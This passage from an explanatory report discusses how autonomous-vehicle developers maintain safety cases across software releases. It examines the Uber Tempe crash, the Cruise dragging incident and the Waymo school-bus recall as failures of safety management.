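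Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. The claims that need most attention differ:

- New software. Staff compare it with the previous release, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends for systems that keep changing. They should also hold it to a fixed limit. If every release may be 2% worse than the last, the twelfth can be 27% worse than where the company started.
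- A new vehicle. Waymo can add special reviews for a new base vehicle or set of sensors. Tracing the old parts through the links in the safety case shows which claims to reopen.
- A new city or type of road. The readiness reviews for the larger service should cover the monitoring team's workload in the old cities too.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists three steps for each change: assessing its effects, repeating verification and validation, and updating the safety case. The simplest policy is to take these steps at every release and leave the case unchanged between releases. Another policy, which catches different problems, is to update the case only when an indicator shows that a claim has failed.

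Suppose the ride-hailing company issues a release every six weeks. Ten days after a release, the depot switches to a detergent that leaves a film, and the rate of obscured lenses doubles to 40 per 10,000 departures. With 50,000 departures a day, that is 100 extra cars a day with an obscured lens. A company that updates only at releases might not notice for 32 days, by which time 3,200 such cars would have left. The indicator's daily count would reach about 200, above the limit of 125, so the company would see the problem the next morning.

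Suppose instead that a release makes the short-range sensor miss one person in ten beside the car, where it used to miss one in fifty. On the figures used earlier for this sensor, the expected rate rises to one injury per 10 million departures, or about one every 200 days. An indicator that counts injuries would probably stay at zero for months. But if the company repeats its 59 staged trials before the release, there is a 99.8% chance that the sensor misses the dummy at least once.

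Updating the case at each release therefore suits changes that the company makes itself, and indicators suit changes in the depot, the streets and the weather. A developer needs both, but doesn't need to rewrite the whole case each time. Reviewing all 300 claims at every six-weekly release would mean about 2,600 reviews a year, and people would soon start to skim. Reviewing only the 30 or so that a typical change affects would mean about 260. Some claims also need a regular review date, because neither a release nor an indicator will prompt anyone to look at them. Herd and Heinemann give the example of whether the test data still represent road conditions. New laws and standards, which Loba and colleagues list as further reasons to update, also arrive independently of the release schedule.

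Loba and colleagues insist that the argument should never be invalid while the vehicles are in service. No company can literally achieve this, because indicators detect a failed claim only after it fails. A company can come close by immediately cutting the service back to what the remaining claims support. For example, if the claim about clean lenses fails at one depot, that depot's cars stay there until someone has wiped the lenses by hand, and the company runs a smaller service while engineers repair the claim.

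## How safety management has failed in practice

Three developers each kept cars on public roads while relying on an assumption that turned out to be doubtful or wrong. Uber assumed that its test drivers were watching the road. Cruise assumed that its cars could safely pull over after a crash, and Waymo assumed that a software update had stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses. One pedestrian died in the Uber crash, and another was severely injured in the Cruise crash. Waymo had reported no collisions when it filed a recall, and a federal investigation is still open.

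### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the last seconds before impact:

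- 5.6 seconds: radar detects the woman, about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle.
- 5.2 to 1.5 seconds: the classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each switch the software discards her earlier positions, so it predicts that she will stay put or travel along the next lane.
- 1.2 seconds: the software recognizes an emergency, then holds back its braking for one second without alerting the operator.
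- 0.2 seconds: an alarm sounds and the software starts to plan a gentle slowdown.
- 0.02 seconds: the operator begins to steer. The car hits the woman at 39 mph.

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. It also designed the software not to brake hard if that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognized the emergency. The Volvo could brake to a stop in about 21 metres on that road. Even with a lag of 0.2 seconds, full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph.

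Volvo's emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed ideal sensors. But in a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

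The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails.

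The investigators found failures in all four components of an SMS. In safety policy, Uber's group had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations did that job despite having no experience in safety management. In risk management, Uber had too few backups for software it knew was unfinished. For safety assurance, Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Safety promotion was also weak, because operators never individually signed the rule against phones.

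Uber had plenty of warning. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually checked recordings only after someone reported a colleague, so the true number could have been much higher. A random check would have taken little effort. If operators used a phone on one trip in ten, watching recordings of 30 random trips would have had a 96% chance of catching at least one case. Instead, in autumn 2017, Uber removed the second person from its cars because a new tablet had made note-taking easier.

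Uber also knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely met such pedestrians and were trained about them. Yet Uber had not designed the software to allow for this possibility. There was little sign of the danger in the crash record, since 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved another vehicle hitting Uber's. The operator had completed the route 73 times and had won a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

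A sound safety case for this testing would probably have exposed the fault. It would have needed to claim that the operator takes over in time whenever the software cannot handle a situation, and to support that claim with evidence of how much operators watched the road. Uber could not even document how often it checked this. A reviewer who followed the argument would also have seen that engineers relied on the operator during emergencies while managers were making the operator's job harder. But a poor safety case could have cited the three-week training course, the phone rule and the cameras as evidence, since all of them existed.

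Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car and alerts when the driver looked away. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and it removed the one-second delay without increasing false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. The problems that had justified turning off the braking and adding the delay were therefore solvable, at least at low speed. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up an SMS, which the company expected to take four to five years. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require safety reports from anyone testing an ADS and to evaluate them, and asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators.

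### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, commissioned two reviews of its worst crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two reviews' timelines to look for safety lessons, which the law firm had excluded from its review.

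On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed against the signal in front of a driverless Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her roughly 20 feet.

The law firm's report stresses that none of this would have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled. Koopman accepts that but identifies several failures in the Cruise car's driving. It sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but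 it did not account for that possibility. The car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it sent the braking command about half a second later.

Exponent found that the car made three errors after the impact (Carrier Management, 2024). It failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about its own position. The car treated the crash as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to leave the traffic lane. It stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this was a shortcoming of the kind ISO 21448 covers. Part of the cause was that the car's own body blocked the lidar's view close to the vehicle, which resembles the uncovered strip in the ride-hailing example.

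Cruise also failed in how it handled the incident. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds, too late to stop the car from setting off, and could see and hear what was happening. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Twenty minutes after the crash, the incident team classed it as minor. Staff had a written plan for such events but did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running, and the team did not clearly establish that the car had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the contractors had watched it happen.

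By the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. According to the law firm's report in Cruise's filing, the company meant to disclose it by playing the full video and letting officials see it for themselves. In three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

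Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the law firm found no intention to deceive. The lawyers based this finding on about 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they did not interview the regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Even if nobody meant to mislead regulators, a company fails to report the worst fact in a video when it leaves them to notice it themselves.

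The earlier signs concerned the whole operation more than this particular manoeuvre. Cruise's cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews and blocked streets. In August 2023, one collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the DMV then asked Cruise to scale back its operations. Koopman takes these incidents as warnings that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. He also suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have pushed designers to make the cars leave the lane quickly, even after a crash. If so, fixing one hazard made another worse, a problem that management of change in an SMS should catch.

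A good safety case could have exposed the driving fault if its claim had been broad enough. Some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence an "insane hypothetical", and a list of foreseeable scenarios might well have left it out. But a claim that the car never moves after a collision until it has located everyone would apply however a person came to be under the car. An engineer looking for evidence for that claim would soon have found the problem of the blocked lidar.

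A drill would have revealed the slow response, if the safety case had required one as evidence that remote staff pass on news of injuries. A safety case could have done less about the meetings with regulators. It can include a claim that the company reports promptly and fully, but that claim is about the behaviour of the same leaders who approve the case.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

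US states generally require drivers to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, since children may be crossing. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around such a bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, gives the dates that follow. Waymo told NHTSA it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and filed a recall on 10 December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked.

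Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). NHTSA's query covers 2,895, nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had reported six.

The first public evidence came from outsiders, in a video and the schools' own records. Waymo's field safety staff may have noticed the behaviour earlier, but if so, they let the cars keep driving near school buses before the repair was ready. Either way, in-service monitoring did not prevent repeated violations. The low crash rate would not have revealed them either, because a car can pass many buses before a child steps out in front of it. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* reports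 that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

Waymo completed the repair quickly, less than seven weeks after the investigation opened. But NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency has not published the total, and the share of incidents after that date does not show whether the rate fell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars passed 10 buses in 20,000 encounters before the update and 15 in 100,000 afterwards. Most of the incidents would have happened after the update, even though the rate had fallen by 70%. That would be real progress, but it would still be false to claim that the cars now stop for school buses.

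Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. A later improvement could explain this, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not cite every violation. NHTSA has made no finding yet. In its query, it will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

Waymo's repairs for flooded roads and construction zones have also been inadequate. These cases suggest that the company is better at making repairs quickly than at showing that they work.

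Unlike Uber in 2018, Waymo already had a formal programme for its safety case. TÜV SÜD audited the programme favourably, and Waymo announced the result in the month it finished the update. The audit mainly examined the programme's policies, so it could be accurate and still miss this problem. Waymo has not published the relevant part of the safety case, so outsiders cannot tell whether a claim about school buses was missing, had poor evidence or lacked an indicator.

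The recall suggests how a test could have missed the defect. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, describes cars that could drive past a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". Some of these cars would have passed a test that checked only whether they stopped. The claim in the safety case has to be that the car stays stopped until the bus's lights go off and its stop arm folds in.

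The company could then have used its fleet to test the repair quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If its cars met 300 such buses a day (an invented figure), that would take ten school days. The company would have to include the schools' records in its count, because a car that fails to recognize a bus will not log a violation. Until it had that evidence, the company could have kept its cars away from school routes at the start and end of the school day.

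### Comparing the three episodes

The table sorts the failures by element of safety management. The entries for Waymo are provisional, and "none published" means only that investigators have not reported a failure of that kind.

| Element | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and leadership | No safety plan and no dedicated safety manager | Leaders concentrated on correcting media reports | None published |
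| Risk management | Software relied on one operator in emergencies, with Volvo's braking switched off | Car could move after a crash without knowing where the pedestrian was | Software let cars pass stopped school buses |
| Assurance | Supervisors rarely watched recordings of operators | Trouble with emergency crews did not lead Cruise to bring back safety drivers | Violations continued after the repair |
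| Training and communication | Operators did not individually sign the phone rule | Contractors' knowledge reached the incident team hours late | None published |
| Emergency response and reporting | Supervisor did not order the drug test that company policy required | Staff abandoned the response plan and did not point out the dragging to regulators | None published |

In each case, someone had important safety information that did not reach the right people in time or did not change what they did. Uber's trainers prepared operators for jaywalkers while its engineers left jaywalking out of the software. Cruise's contractors watched the car drag a woman while its incident team classed the crash as minor. School staff in Austin and Atlanta were recording violations by Waymo's cars. Developers can already address this problem by giving trainers, contractors and school staff a direct way to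 report, and by checking how long a report takes to reach someone who can stop the fleet.

Hindsight makes safety cases look more effective than they are. Anyone who knows how a crash happened can write the claim that would have prevented it, but an author working beforehand has to pick out that claim from hundreds of others. The argument that a safety case would have helped is strongest for Uber, because the missing evidence concerned the main safeguard against every software failure. Before the Cruise crash, a careful author could also have written the claim about moving after a collision. The causes of Waymo's later incidents are still unknown, so it is too early to say which claim failed.

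The Uber, Cruise and Waymo episodes are too few to show which element of safety management fails most often. They became public because someone died, a regulator suspended a permit or a camera was running, so failures that drew less attention are missing. The evidence also varies in depth. Independent investigators examined Uber, a law firm examined Cruise on behalf of the company and its owner, and NHTSA has only begun its second look at how Waymo's vehicles behave around school buses.

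The episodes also do not show how often safety management prevented harm. Suppose one company's staff catch 95 of 100 dangerous faults before anyone is hurt, and another's catch 5 of 10. Investigators would find five failures at each company, even though the first caught a much larger share of its faults. Developers could make such comparisons possible by publishing how many hazards their own staff found and fixed, and how many they learned about from outsiders.
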